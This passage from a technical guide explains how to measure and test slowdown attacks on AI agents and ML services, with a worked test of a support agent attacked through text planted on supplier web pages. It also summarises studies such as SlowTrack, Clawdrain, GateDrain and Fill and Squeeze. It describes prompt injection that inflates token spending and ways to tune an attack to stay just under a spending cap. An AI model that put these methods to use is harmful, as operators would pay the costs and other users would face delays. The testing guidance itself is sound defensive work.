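| Money | Loss to whoever pays the bill | Waste under a flat-rate plan |
| Other users' waiting time | Harm to people who share the server | Waste that the server's spare capacity absorbs |

Testers need to count each kind of token separately because prices differ. Weinberger and Hozez separate ordinary input, input stored in the provider's cache, input read back from the cache, and output. In their tests of Claude Code, storing text in the cache cost 1.25 times the normal input price and reading it back cost one-tenth. At assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a million tokens read from the cache cost 30 cents and a million output tokens cost $15, but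 a single total would count them equally. Reasoning tokens also need their own count if the provider reports them, because otherwise a tester may not see why a short answer was expensive.

Counting only one kind of token can mislead. In the same study, Weinberger and Hozez tested software that shortens tool results before the model reads them. The most aggressive version removed 38.4% of tool-result tokens, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Tool results accounted for only about 3.3% of the cost, so removing those tokens would have saved about 1.3% even without side effects. Shortened results can add to the cost by making an agent search again or take extra turns.

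Steps and tool calls are easy to count and good for revealing loops, but they are poor measures of damage. The malicious tool server that Zhou and colleagues tested did its damage in only about six calls per request. Call counts don't predict delay well either. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with business software, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning made the most tool calls of any model, 7.68 per task, but had the lowest average model response time, 5.86 seconds.

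Elapsed time should include the time tools take, and it means little without a description of the hardware and its load. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) doesn't report elapsed time for its large comparison of agents because many tests ran at once, and providers' rate limits could have caused delays that a normal user wouldn't experience.

A company that runs its own model can measure the power its machines use, and a robot's owner can read its battery, but a customer of a hosted model usually can't measure the energy it uses. Energy figures from one machine also don't apply well to another, because some chips skip work that others do in full.

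Money is a useful measure because it combines different kinds of token in proportion to their prices, as *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that monitor websites, points out. But prices change. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 model fell by 80% after its release. With a price cut of that size, monthly spending would stay flat even if token use rose fivefold.

Some runs have no individual price. *CRM-Agent-Bench* left three models out of its cost ranking because they ran on the researchers' own machines. *Identical Runs, Different Results* used flat-rate plans for every run, so it estimated costs by applying published prices to the token counts. Such estimates are useful but can miss part of a real bill. When Weinberger and Hozez rebuilt their bills from token counts, 8.7% of the total remained unexplained.

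Other users' waiting time doesn't appear in the agent's records. A tester can measure it by timing a separate job on the same server, as Zhou and colleagues did, but only someone with access to the server can control how busy it is.

### Success weighted by path length

Robot navigation has had a standard measure that combines success and efficiency since 2018. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

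SPL = (1 ÷ *N*) × sum over all runs of *S* × *ℓ* ÷ max(*p*, *ℓ*)

*N* is the number of runs. For each run, *S* is 1 if the robot reached its goal and 0 if it didn't, *ℓ* is the length of the shortest possible path, and *p* is the length of the path the robot took. A failed run scores 0, a run that reaches the goal by the shortest path scores 1, and a run that reaches it by a path twice as long scores 0.5.

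Suppose an attacked robot reaches its goal in 95% of runs, and each successful path is 1.55 times the shortest. Its SPL is 0.95 ÷ 1.55, or 0.61. With the same success rate and the shortest paths, it would be 0.95. The success rate alone would show no change. (The edited instructions that Wu and colleagues tested raised the number of robot actions by the same average ratio, but that study didn't measure path length.)

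SPL remains in wide use. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls it a key metric. It has several weaknesses as a measure of slowdown, though:

- **It ignores wasted time.** Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, point out that a robot can turn on the spot without lowering its score. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that pausing is free too, and that the shortest path may be slower or use more energy than a longer one with gentler turns.
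- **It treats all failures alike.** A robot that travels 30 meters and stops just short of the goal scores 0, as does one that never moves.
- **It limits how much a single run can count.** Applied to the tokens in the 100-task example, with the clean run in place of the shortest path, the score would fall only from 1.00 to 0.95. The five expensive runs can't lose more than one point each out of 100, even if they use a million times the normal number of tokens.

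Most agent tasks also have no known shortest path. A map gives the shortest route across a building, but nobody knows the fewest steps needed to fix a particular software bug or answer a research question. A tester can use the matched clean run as the baseline instead. The score then measures the change the attack caused, not how efficient the agent is. For example, if a task needs 10 steps and the agent takes 40 in the clean run and 60 under attack, the score against the clean run is 40/60, or 0.67. Against the shortest path, it would be 10/60, or 0.17.

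A combined score also hides the reason for a change. Anderson and colleagues show that an SPL of 0.5 can mean that half the runs failed and the rest took the shortest path, or that every run succeeded but took a path twice as long as necessary. An operator would respond differently to each case. Anderson and colleagues recommend SPL as the main measure but encourage researchers to also report others, including the spread of path ratios, contacts with obstacles, time and energy.

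### How far agent benchmarks report cost

In 2024, agent developers often competed on accuracy and gave cost less prominence. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran three well-known coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with simple methods, such as asking the same model again when its code failed the example tests. One of the agents, LATS, cost over 50 times as much as a simple method, and no agent was significantly more accurate. None of the papers introducing the three agents reported cost as a main result.

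The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* made such comparisons routine for a larger set of agents. It covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks and plots accuracy against dollars spent and tokens used. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one combination of model and agent software cost $171 and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by two percentage points.

Reporting has improved unevenly since then. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, finds that most public leaderboards still rank agents by a single outcome score and that public cost figures are sparse. *SentinelBench* makes cost reporting optional and relies on agents to supply their own counts. This works poorly for slowdown tests because a run that crashes or reaches its limit may never write the file containing those counts.

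Other recent benchmarks give enough detail to spot waste. *CRM-Agent-Bench* plots success against response time, tokens and tool calls, and finds that resource use varies far more than accuracy. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), a study of agents that look for security flaws, includes unsuccessful runs in its totals. With the same DeepSeek model and the same ten tasks, OpenCode solved all ten for $8.58, or 86 cents per solved task, while the Cybench agent solved five for $49.34, or $9.87 per solved task.

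Nadgir and colleagues also measure how much an agent's token use varies when it repeats a task. They argue that benchmarks remain useful for measuring this variation after the best agents reach nearly perfect accuracy. On their corrected version of CORE-Bench, one agent solved all 39 tasks and several others missed only one. A tester could use an agent this reliable to study slowdowns, because ordinary failures would rarely obscure the result.

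These benchmarks measure ordinary runs. A buyer can use them to see which agents are expensive, but an agent that is cheap on a benchmark may still be easy to slow down.

### The case for keeping success first

Agents exist to complete tasks, so a cheap wrong answer may be worth nothing. Success rates are also more stable than costs. Kapoor and colleagues accept that researchers comparing models have good reasons to avoid dollar figures, because prices fall over time and large providers can charge less for reasons unrelated to a model's quality. A benchmark that ranked models by price would need constant revision.

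They reply that accuracy means little if developers can raise it with unlimited retries. They cite AlphaCode, a programming system that solved almost no problems with one attempt each, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. They also distinguish researchers from people choosing an agent for a product, for whom the current price is what matters. Publishing token counts with the dollar figures serves both groups, since anyone can then recalculate the cost at new prices. The counts should separate cached from uncached input because Weinberger and Hozez found a tenfold difference in price between them.

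The success rate should still come first in the results of a slowdown test, because it shows whether the attack was task-preserving. The mean, p99 and total cost of all runs, including failures, should appear beside it. Cost alone would be a worse headline figure than success alone, because an attack that made the agent give up on every task would lower the cost and look like an improvement.

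## How to run a slowdown test

A slowdown test runs an agent on the same tasks with and without an attack, then checks whether the agent still completes them and how much more time or compute it uses. For example, a company whose support agent answers customers' questions by reading suppliers' web pages might want to know what would happen if someone planted text on one supplier's pages.

### Describe the attacker

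The test plan should state what the attacker can change, what they know about the system, and how much they can spend. Gu and colleagues recommend separating the one-time cost of developing an attack from the cost of each delivery, and including failed attempts in the total.

OTora, which lures an agent to a page containing a hard reasoning problem, shows how much an attack can cost the attacker. Li and colleagues spent about $10 in fees to find a lure for a shopping agent running GPT-3.5-Turbo. Finding an effective problem for the page then took 900 trial runs of the agent. The attacker pays for those runs, so the victim would have to run the poisoned task roughly 900 times before losing as much as the attacker had spent. An attacker might accept that for a page that thousands of agents read, but not for one rare task. Gu and colleagues add that someone who wants to cause physical harm may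 not care about the cost.

In the example, the attacker can edit one supplier's pages but not the agent's instructions. They know which model the agent uses but can't see its internal values, and they have $100 to spend on finding effective text.

### Choose the tasks and build matched pairs

The company draws 200 tasks at random from recent customer requests and finalizes the list before seeing any results. Each task has a clean version and an attacked version that differ only in the planted text.

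A third version, with a harmless note in place of the hostile one, is worth the extra runs because any change to what an agent reads can change its costs. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found that replacing a full task description with a short summary raised a coding agent's spending by 29.7%, with no attacker involved. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) used original, harmless and hostile versions in 3,168 runs of AgentDojo, a public set of office and banking tasks for testing how agents respond to planted instructions.

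That study also recorded whether the planted text reached the model. If the agent never opens the poisoned page, a normal bill doesn't show that it would resist the attack. The company should therefore report results for all tasks and, separately, for the tasks in which the agent read the text.

The planted text must also leave the task intact. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) built 3,678 versions of 618 tasks, each with a clean "twin". Because an edit can accidentally complete a task, they checked that an agent that did nothing would fail every version.

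### Add tasks that are honestly difficult

Running difficult tasks without an attack shows how many resources legitimate work can use. If these tasks use as many as the attacked runs, a limit low enough to stop the attack will also stop some customers' requests.

Human judgement is a poor way to choose these tasks. Bai and colleagues compared experts' time estimates for 500 software problems with the tokens agents used, and found only a modest correlation (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). About 11% of the problems rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes. It is better to pick tasks that used many tokens in clean pilot runs, then run them again for the actual test, because some will have used that many only by chance.

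The company adds 40 such tasks. In fresh clean runs, most cost between 60 cents and $1.40, while ordinary tasks average 10 cents.

### Start from an existing test suite where one fits

No standard slowdown test exists yet. Gu and colleagues find that studies disagree even on what counts as success. A tester can still borrow parts of existing suites:

- AgentDojo provides tasks and places to plant text, but its purpose is to test whether an agent obeys hostile instructions.
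- BackDrop, Lia and Dipta's suite, provides matched task versions. The "cost" it reports is the share of tasks lost, not money or tokens.
- AgentDoS searches an agent's code for operations that can use up memory or disk space, then writes prompts to trigger them. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, used it to find 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 open-source agents, at about $44 in model fees per agent. It reports a problem only when the agent stops responding, so it would miss an agent that finishes at ten times the price. Access to the tool is restricted to vetted researchers.
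- Giskard's *Denial Of Service*, a page of documentation from a testing company, lists a "Reasoning DoS" probe that compares response time and token count.

A company with its own request logs will usually learn more from those, because its costs depend on its own tools and customers.

### Fix the settings and repeat the runs

Both versions of a task need the same model version, reasoning setting, output limit, tools and hardware, and the same limits on each run. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) stopped every run at 120 steps, $2 or five hours, and counted any run that reached a limit as a failure.

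Each run should start in a fresh session, and the order of clean and attacked runs should be random. If all the clean runs come first, they may fill the provider's cache and make the attacked runs look cheaper. If the clean runs happen at night and the attacked runs during the day, the attacked runs may look slow only because the servers are busier.

One run of each version is rarely enough. Smékal ran five coding tasks under many settings, 15 times per setting, and found that repeated runs typically varied by a factor of 1.34 (one standard deviation). With that much variation, the ratio between one attacked run and one clean run would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5 even if the attack had no effect. Averaging three runs on each side reduces that factor to about 1.3. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) warns that a difference of around 10% on a single task may still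 be noise after ten runs on each side.

The company chooses three runs per version, since more tasks usually add more information than more repeats.

### Isolate the test and cap its total cost

A successful slowdown test increases spending, so it needs its own account with a spending limit that the agent can't raise. The company's agent has a hard cap of $1.50 per run. The company runs four versions of 200 tasks (clean, with a harmless note, and with each of two attacks) three times each. With the difficult tasks, that makes 2,520 runs, which could cost up to $3,780. The company expects to spend about $500 and sets the account limit at $1,000. It runs all versions of a task close together so that if it reaches the account limit, it will still have complete sets of results for the tasks already tested.

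In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a good example of safe practice. They attacked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, using their own installations and accounts. They watched the bills during the test and switched off scheduled tasks that could have started more runs. An agent that needs the web can read local copies of pages, which keeps the planted text away from other people's agents. A test on a hosted model still uses servers shared with other customers, so the tester should get the provider's permission first.

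An isolated test should still use the full agent rather than a simplified one. The malicious skill in the Clawdrain tests required long number sequences before it would return its data, much like the tool server that Zhou and colleagues simulated. Output rose by a factor of 2 to 16 in the full OpenClaw installation, compared with 66 to 658 in the simulator. Ordinary OpenClaw requests were longer to begin with, and some models wrote a short script to produce the sequences instead of writing them out, which an agent unable to run code couldn't have done.

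### Tune the attack to the limits

A test attack that ignores the agent's limits gives a misleading result. If spending is capped at $1.50, text that makes the agent work for as long as possible will make it hit the cap, the task will fail, and someone will probably notice. An attacker who knows or guesses the cap can aim for $1.20 instead. Li and colleagues point out that an attack can also get around a per-step limit by spreading the extra work over more steps.

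The test should include at least one attack that ignores the limits and one tuned to stay below them. Varying the strength of the attacks also helps. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) runs three attacks at several strengths and reports tokens and success side by side, which shows the strength at which an attack starts to make tasks fail as well as lengthen them.

Reusing one planted text for every task also understates the threat. OTora worked on 87% of shopping tasks when Li and colleagues tuned it to each task with full access to the model. A version tuned on one task and tried on 50 others worked on 31%. Without access to the model's internal values, the figures were 48% and 19%. If the company can't tune the attack for every task, it should tune it for a random sample of tasks and report those results separately from the results for the reused text.

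### Compare costs within pairs and resample by task

The analysis starts by dividing the average cost of each task's attacked runs by the average cost of its clean runs. A ratio suits this data because variation grows with cost. Smékal found that settings with twice the average cost also had about twice the spread in dollars.

Dividing the median attacked cost by the median clean cost can give a different result from taking the median of the paired ratios. Suppose three tasks cost 10, 20 and 100 cents without an attack, and the attack raises only the first, to 100 cents. The median cost rises from 20 to 100 cents, a factor of 5. But dividing each task's attacked cost by its clean cost gives ratios of 10, 1 and 1, so the median ratio is 1. The total bill rises by a factor of 1.7. Gu and colleagues say that researchers shouldn't present a comparison with a typical value as a set of paired ratios.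 The factors published in *Clawdrain* are ratios of medians.

A slowdown test should report absolute costs alongside ratios. In the strongest basic version of the Clawdrain attack, the cost of a request rose from 1.9 to 28.6 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a factor of about 15. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 19 cents to $1.01, a factor of 5.4 but about three times as much extra money. The Claude run also did not return the right result.

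Confidence intervals should treat the task as the unit, because repeated runs of one task resemble each other. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, measured a correlation of 0.48 between runs of the same task. With three runs per task, 600 runs then carry about as much information as 306 independent ones:

600 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.48) ≈ 306

The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples tasks. A program draws 200 tasks at random from the 200 tested, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs for each task drawn. It calculates the result from those runs, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 90% or 95% of the results. Gu and colleagues also warn that timing one input a hundred times shows how noisy the clock is, but not how the attack affects other inputs. If the test measures delays for other users of a server, the independent unit is one complete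 run of the workload.

The report should also give p95 and p99, but with 200 tasks these are rough estimates. Only six of the 600 runs lie above p99, and all six may come from two tasks.

### Require success and cost to pass together

The agent passes only if the data rule out both a large fall in success and a large rise in cost. Before the test, the company sets these conditions:

- **Success:** the lower end of the interval for the change in success rate must be above −5 percentage points.
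- **Cost:** the upper end of the interval for total attacked cost divided by total clean cost must be below 1.5.

Each interval contains the middle 90% of the bootstrap results, which leaves a 5% chance of error at the relevant end. Requiring both conditions doesn't make a wrong pass more likely.

Finding no statistically significant fall in success doesn't show that success held steady, because a small or noisy test may miss a real fall. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of cheaper ways to control agents, set a margin of 2 points for the largest acceptable fall. One model's fall wasn't statistically significant, but the data were consistent with a fall of up to 5 points, so the result didn't meet the margin. *Stateful CARS* (2026) had the same problem with only 15 tasks. Its intervals were wider than its 10-point margin in four of six comparisons,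 and the paper estimates that it would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

Setting the margin is partly a business decision. *ETA* (2026), a study of a method for speeding up agents, set its margin by measuring differences between versions that should have performed identically. This guards against choosing a convenient margin after seeing the results, but it gives a noisier test a looser margin. It is better for the company to set the margin at the largest loss it could tolerate, then compare two sets of clean runs to check that the test is precise enough to detect a loss of that size.

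### The verdict on 200 tasks

The agent read the planted text in 20 of the 200 tasks. The harmless note raised costs by 2%, so extra text alone explains little of what happened under attack.

| Measure | Clean | Attack that ignores the cap | Attack tuned to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 92% | 83% | 91% |
| Mean cost | $0.10 | $0.24 | $0.21 |
| Median cost | $0.09 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| p95 cost | $0.17 | $1.50 | $1.20 |
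| p99 cost | $0.21 | $1.50 | $1.40 |
| Total cost ÷ clean total | 1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Under the tuned attack, success fell by 1 point, with an interval from about −3.4 to +1.4, which meets the first condition. The cost ratio was 2.1, with an interval from about 1.7 to 2.5. The whole interval is above 1.5, so the agent fails the test. If the interval had run from 1.3 to 1.7, the result would have been inconclusive, and the company would have needed more tasks.

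The result of this test depends on the choice of average. The geometric mean, a common way to average ratios, is about 1.3 for the 200 paired ratios, with an upper end of about 1.4. The agent would have passed by this measure even though its bill had doubled, because the geometric mean describes the effect on a typical task, while the company pays for the total across all tasks.

The attacker spent $90 searching for the tuned text, including failed attempts. Each run in which the agent read the text cost the company an extra $1.10, so the company's losses exceed the attacker's spending after 82 such runs. If the company gets 10,000 requests a day and the agent reads the page in a tenth of them, that takes about two hours. The company then continues to lose $1,100 a day.

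Gu and colleagues recommend reporting five things about any such test:

| What to report | In the example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access, knowledge and budget | Can edit one supplier's pages, knows the model but can't see inside it, has $100 |
| Cost, including a measure that doesn't depend on the hardware | Dollars and tokens, with running time if the hardware is described |
| Baseline | Clean runs of the same tasks, averaging 10 cents |
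| Effect on the whole service | $1,100 a day in extra fees |
| Defenses in place | Hard cap of $1.50 per run, which the tuned attack stayed below |

### What 200 clean results can rule out

Suppose the company changes the agent and runs it once on each of 200 new tasks under attack. No run costs more than 50 cents, the most the company will pay for an ordinary request. The true rate of more expensive runs could still be about 1.5%. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 200 independent runs is (1 − *p*)^200, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.015. The test therefore can't rule out lower rates with 95% confidence.

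Under the rule of three, if *n* independent runs produce no event, the upper limit on the event's rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. After 200 tasks with no expensive runs, the limit is 1.5%, or 150 expensive runs a day at 10,000 requests a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 different tasks. Running the same 200 tasks 15 times each wouldn't be enough, because if the attack fails on a task once, it will probably fail on that task again.

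The limit is also looser for the runs that matter most, those in which the agent read the planted text. If that happened in only 20 of the 200 runs, the test shows only that fewer than about 14% of such runs are expensive.

The bound also assumes that future inputs will resemble the tested ones, so it is less reliable against an adaptive attacker, who can try many inputs and keep one that works. If 1.5% of inputs cause a slowdown, an attacker who tries 200 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and can then use it in every request. The 1.5% figure is therefore an estimate only for the attack as tested, and a determined attacker could exceed it.

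### Common errors in published results

| Error | How it appears in a report | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the baseline by the attacked quantity | "Compared with ordinary requests of similar length" | Hides the increase |
| Dividing by a tiny or zero baseline | A large factor without the clean figure, or a small constant added to the denominator | Exaggerates the damage |
| Counting cut-off runs as cheap | Fewer runs in the cost results than in the success results | Hides the worst runs |
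| Omitting the attacker's cost | A factor with no search costs or failed attempts | Makes an impractical attack look practical |

If an attack makes an agent write 20,000 tokens and the tester compares it with ordinary requests that produce about as many, the slowdown factor will be close to one. Gu and colleagues therefore require testers to match requests on features that the attack can't change, such as the type of task and the length of the answer the agent gives without the attack.

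Clean runs often make no tool calls. If the attacked run makes six, the ratio of attacked to clean calls is undefined. Adding a constant to the denominator makes the result depend on the constant, since adding 1 gives a factor of 6 and adding 0.01 gives 600. Testers should instead report that the attack added six calls.

A run stopped by a limit would have continued without it, so its recorded usage is a minimum. In 46% of the trials of the strongest attack that Manu and colleagues tested, the model was still writing when it reached the token limit. An average over such trials depends as much on the limit as on the attack. If the deployed agent has the same limit, though, the recorded usage is what the operator would pay for, and any further harm appears as failed tasks.

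Leaving out these cut-off runs is worse. *PAC-CF* (2026), a study of a method for making model-guided searches cheaper, measures success on all tasks but, as it states, measures savings only on pairs in which neither run was cut off. A slowdown test needs the costs of cut-off runs too. A tester can estimate missing costs from the request log. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, such estimates were within ten cents of the reported cost for every run that had one.

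## When a slower component becomes a failed service

Gu and colleagues argue that whether a slower component stops a service depends on the system around it, starting with how much of the total time the component normally takes. One component can become hundreds of times slower without anyone noticing, while a much smaller slowdown in another stops the service.

### How far one slow stage delays a task

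Suppose an agent's stages run one after another and normally take *T* seconds in total. One stage takes a share *f* of that time, or *fT* seconds, and the rest take (1 − *f*)*T*. If an attack makes the stage take *A* times as long, the total becomes:

(1 − *f*)*T* + *AfT* = *T* × (1 + *f*(*A* − 1))

The task misses a deadline of *D* seconds when this total exceeds *D*, which happens when:

*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1) ÷ *f*

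Suppose an agent normally answers in 10 seconds, and the application that called it gives up after 30. If a search tool takes half a second and the other stages take 9.5, the search can take up to 20.5 seconds before the agent misses the deadline. An attack would therefore have to make the search take more than 41 times as long. If the model spends 6 of the 10 seconds writing, an attack on the writing would only have to make it take about 4.3 times as long.

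The formula also works for money, with a budget in place of the deadline. If output tokens normally account for 2 cents of a 10-cent task, making the output 315 times as long raises the cost to about $6.38.

The formula overstates the delay when stages run at the same time. A half-second search that runs alongside a 4-second model call adds no delay until the search takes more than 4 seconds, eight times its normal length. If an attack adds calls instead of lengthening them, *A* should be based on the total time in the stage, not the time per call.

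Most studies report only how much slower the component became. Gu and colleagues recommend also reporting the component's normal share of the total time, the normal total and the deadline. A tester can usually get the first two from the timing logs of clean runs.

### SlowTrack: from a slow tracker to a crash

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacks the camera systems of self-driving cars. In these systems, a detector passes the objects it finds to a tracker. It usually passes only a limited number per image, so an attacker can't overload the tracker with a single image. But the tracker remembers an object for a while after it disappears, in case it is only hidden from view.

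SlowTrack makes false objects appear in one part of the image, then in another, and brings each group back just before the tracker would delete it. With a limit of 300 objects per image and a memory of 30 images, the tracker's list could grow toward 9,000 objects.

Across four systems, two sets of video and three graphics processors, tracking time rose by an average of 453.8 times its normal value, and the whole system's time rose by 28.4 times. In the formula, the total increase is the stage's increase multiplied by *f*, the stage's normal share of the total time, so tracking normally took about 28.4 ÷ 453.8, or 6%, of the time.

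The results behind that average vary widely. The table gives the results for one video dataset on one processor. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| System | Increase in tracking time | Increase in total time | Total time, attacked | Total time, clean | Tracking's normal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 225.5 times | 50.9 times | 1,082 ms | 21 ms | 23% |
| FairMOT | 279.5 times | 38.4 times | 1,731 ms | 44 ms | 14% |
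| ByteTrack | 168.7 times | 9.5 times | 621 ms | 59 ms | 6% |
| BoT-SORT | 59.1 times | 25.3 times | 4,101 ms | 156 ms | 43% |

BoT-SORT had the smallest increase in tracking time but by far the longest delay, because it was slow to begin with and spent much of its time on tracking. Across all the tests, tracking's share of the time ranged from about 2% to 44%. A few extreme results for FairMOT pull up the average increase of 453.8; the median was about 236.

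To test whether the delay would matter on the road, Ma and colleagues modeled it and injected it into Baidu Apollo, a full self-driving system, running in a simulator. In one scenario, another car changed lanes; in the other, the self-driving car approached an intersection with a stop sign. The self-driving car crashed in 76 of 80 runs (95%) under attack and never crashed otherwise. Phantom Sponges and Overload, two earlier attacks that target only the detector, caused crashes in 20% and 41% of runs, respectively.

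The simulation shows what a delay of this size can do, but it did not run the attack on images as the car drove. The attacker also needs full knowledge of the detector. The attack is not task-preserving, because a car under it would get results that were wrong as well as late. Gu and colleagues report a later measurement in which the average number of objects on ByteTrack's list rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7 and its tracking accuracy score fell from 57.19 to 1.08.

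*SlowPerception* (2024) carried out the attack in the physical world by projecting patterns into the scene. The average delay was 2.5 seconds, and tracking accounted for 99% of it. At 50 kilometers an hour, a car travels about 35 meters in that time.

### When a ceiling keeps the service safe

A limit on a stage's work also limits how much an attack can slow that stage. If the search tool in the example has a 10-second timeout, one search can take at most 20 times as long as normal. That is below the threshold of 41, and the agent finishes in 19.5 seconds. But the timeout applies to each call. If the agent tries the search three times and each attempt times out, the total would be at least 39.5 seconds, so the application stops waiting before the agent finishes.

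Many limits on output length are too high to help against these attacks. Gu and colleagues cite a count of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 of which had limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

The spare time before the deadline matters as much as the size of the slowdown. In the *TrackFlood* experiments, the deadline was 33 milliseconds, the time between images at 30 per second. Small image changes slowed the system with ByteTrack, but it still met every deadline. When the changes were four times as strong, one detector missed 62% of its deadlines with ByteTrack and all of them with two other trackers. BoT-SORT slowed down less in relative terms because it spends a large, fixed amount of time correcting for camera movement. That correction takes most of the 33 milliseconds, so BoT-SORT missed some deadlines even under weak attacks.

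### When a limit turns delay into lost work

A timeout or a full queue stops a delay from growing but leaves work unfinished. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this on chains of models in which one model's output decides which model runs next. In a traffic-monitoring chain, a detector sends people to one model and cars to another that reads license plates. Reading a plate takes about 32 times as much computation as processing a person. False detections of cars raised the chain's total computation 1,254-fold, compared with 41-fold for false detections of people.

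Choosing the most computationally demanding route increased computation up to 2,407-fold across the chains, compared with 117-fold for the best attack aimed at a single model. An operator who applies the share formula should therefore check every route through the system, including those that ordinary inputs rarely take.

The researchers then added common safeguards to a more realistic version of the traffic chain. A filter for low-confidence detections didn't help, because the attack produces false objects with high confidence. Without a limit on the queues between models, throughput fell from 0.578 to 0.006 images per second, or from one image every 1.7 seconds to one every 2.8 minutes. Limiting the queues restored throughput, but only because the system silently dropped 96.7% of the detections.

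Most detections during such an attack are false, so the 96.7% doesn't measure how many real cars the system lost. But a full queue has no way to distinguish real cars from false ones, and if it drops detections at random, it loses real cars at about the same rate. An operator who watched only throughput would think the safeguard had worked.

### State that outlasts the attack

Some systems stay impaired after the attacker stops. *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from many customers to several model servers. When requests to a server fail, the gateway avoids that server for a while. It keeps one record of which servers to avoid for all customers, so one customer's failed requests can shut the others out of a working server.

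In five test runs, 54 of 60 requests from the affected customers still went to a fallback after the server recovered. Keeping a separate record for each customer reduced that number to zero, although the gateway then sent more requests to servers that had used up their quotas.

Unfinished work also takes time to clear. Suppose an attack leaves a server with 60 seconds of extra work, and normal traffic keeps it busy 90% of the time. The server can spend only a tenth of its time on the extra work, so it needs 10 minutes to catch up. A slowdown test should keep measuring until response times return to normal.

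### Why a busy server fails first

On a shared server, a modest increase in work can cause long waits for everyone. The simplest model has one server, requests that arrive at random, service times that vary at random, and a queue of unlimited length. The load, *ρ*, is the share of time the server is busy. If a request takes *s* seconds of work on average, it also waits *sρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*) seconds in the queue. Adding the two gives:

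mean response time = *s* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

At a load of 0.45, the mean response time is 1.8 times the service time. If demand rises by a factor of 2.16, the load becomes 0.97 and the mean response time rises to about 36 times the service time, making responses about 20 times slower. On a server with a load of 0.10, the same increase in demand would make them only 15% slower.

In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) used this effect against an image-recognition service. A small model on each user's device answers when it is confident and forwards the image to a larger model in the cloud when it isn't. Slight changes to the attacker's images made the small model less confident, which raised the share it forwarded from 46.3% to 99.9%. Each attacking client therefore created 2.16 times as much work for the cloud without sending any more requests. A limit on each client's total requests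 wouldn't catch this, so the researchers' defense limits forwarded requests instead.

They tested the effect in a simulated queue, using service times measured on a data-center processor. With half of the 50 clients attacking, the load on the cloud server rose from 0.63 to 1.00. For the other clients' forwarded requests, p99 rose by a factor of between 2.26 and 12.8, depending on how arrivals were spaced.

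The range comes almost entirely from the clean runs, in which p99 varied from 133 to 757 milliseconds. Under attack it was always between 1.6 and 1.7 seconds. The simulated server held at most 64 requests, which take about 1.75 seconds to process, and refused the rest. The factor of 12.8 therefore partly reflects the queue limit, and a longer queue would have meant longer waits and fewer refusals.

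The attack requires a server that is already fairly busy and an attacker who controls many clients. With 40% of the clients attacking, the load was about 0.93, and p99 latency ranged from 266 to 1,062 milliseconds. The altered images also lowered the cloud model's accuracy from 90.6% to 82.4%, so some of the attacker's own requests got wrong answers.

### Long outputs and full memory

A language model's server can often handle long answers without making other users wait. Older servers processed requests in fixed groups and waited for the longest answer in each. Current ones use continuous batching, which lets a new request join as soon as another finishes. Wang, Fan and colleagues tested such a server in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026), with 50% to 75% of requests coming from an attack that produces very long outputs. Other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for the first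 token and about 7% longer for each later token.

The weak point is the KV cache. A new request can start only if the cache has room for it. On a server that handles requests strictly in order, a request that doesn't fit blocks every request behind it, even those small enough to fit. If running requests outgrow the cache, the server has to pause one and later restore or recompute its cached data.

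Wang and colleagues designed an attack called Fill and Squeeze around these two events. Long outputs fill the cache, and then short ones repeatedly push it over the limit. The attacker judges how full the cache is from how quickly their own requests are answered. The table compares how long other users waited for the first token under Fill and Squeeze with how long they waited when the researchers sent the same kind of long-output prompts at fixed intervals.

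| Model | No attack | Long outputs at fixed intervals | Fill and Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.85 s | 35.95 s |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 10.55 s | 104.50 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 0.08 s | 13.29 s | 16.08 s |

The timing made a large difference on the first two models but little on the third. Fill and Squeeze also cost the attacker less on the first two, and about the same on the third. But the middle column doesn't support the researchers' broader claim that long-output attacks are largely ineffective against modern servers, because a wait that grows from 0.08 to 13 seconds is a serious failure.

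Long outputs seem to slow other users' requests gradually as the cache fills, and severely once it is full. The earlier experiments fit this pattern. The malicious tool server roughly halved the speed of a separate job without filling the cache, while Li and colleagues' ThinkTrap prompts filled a small server's memory and nearly stopped it.

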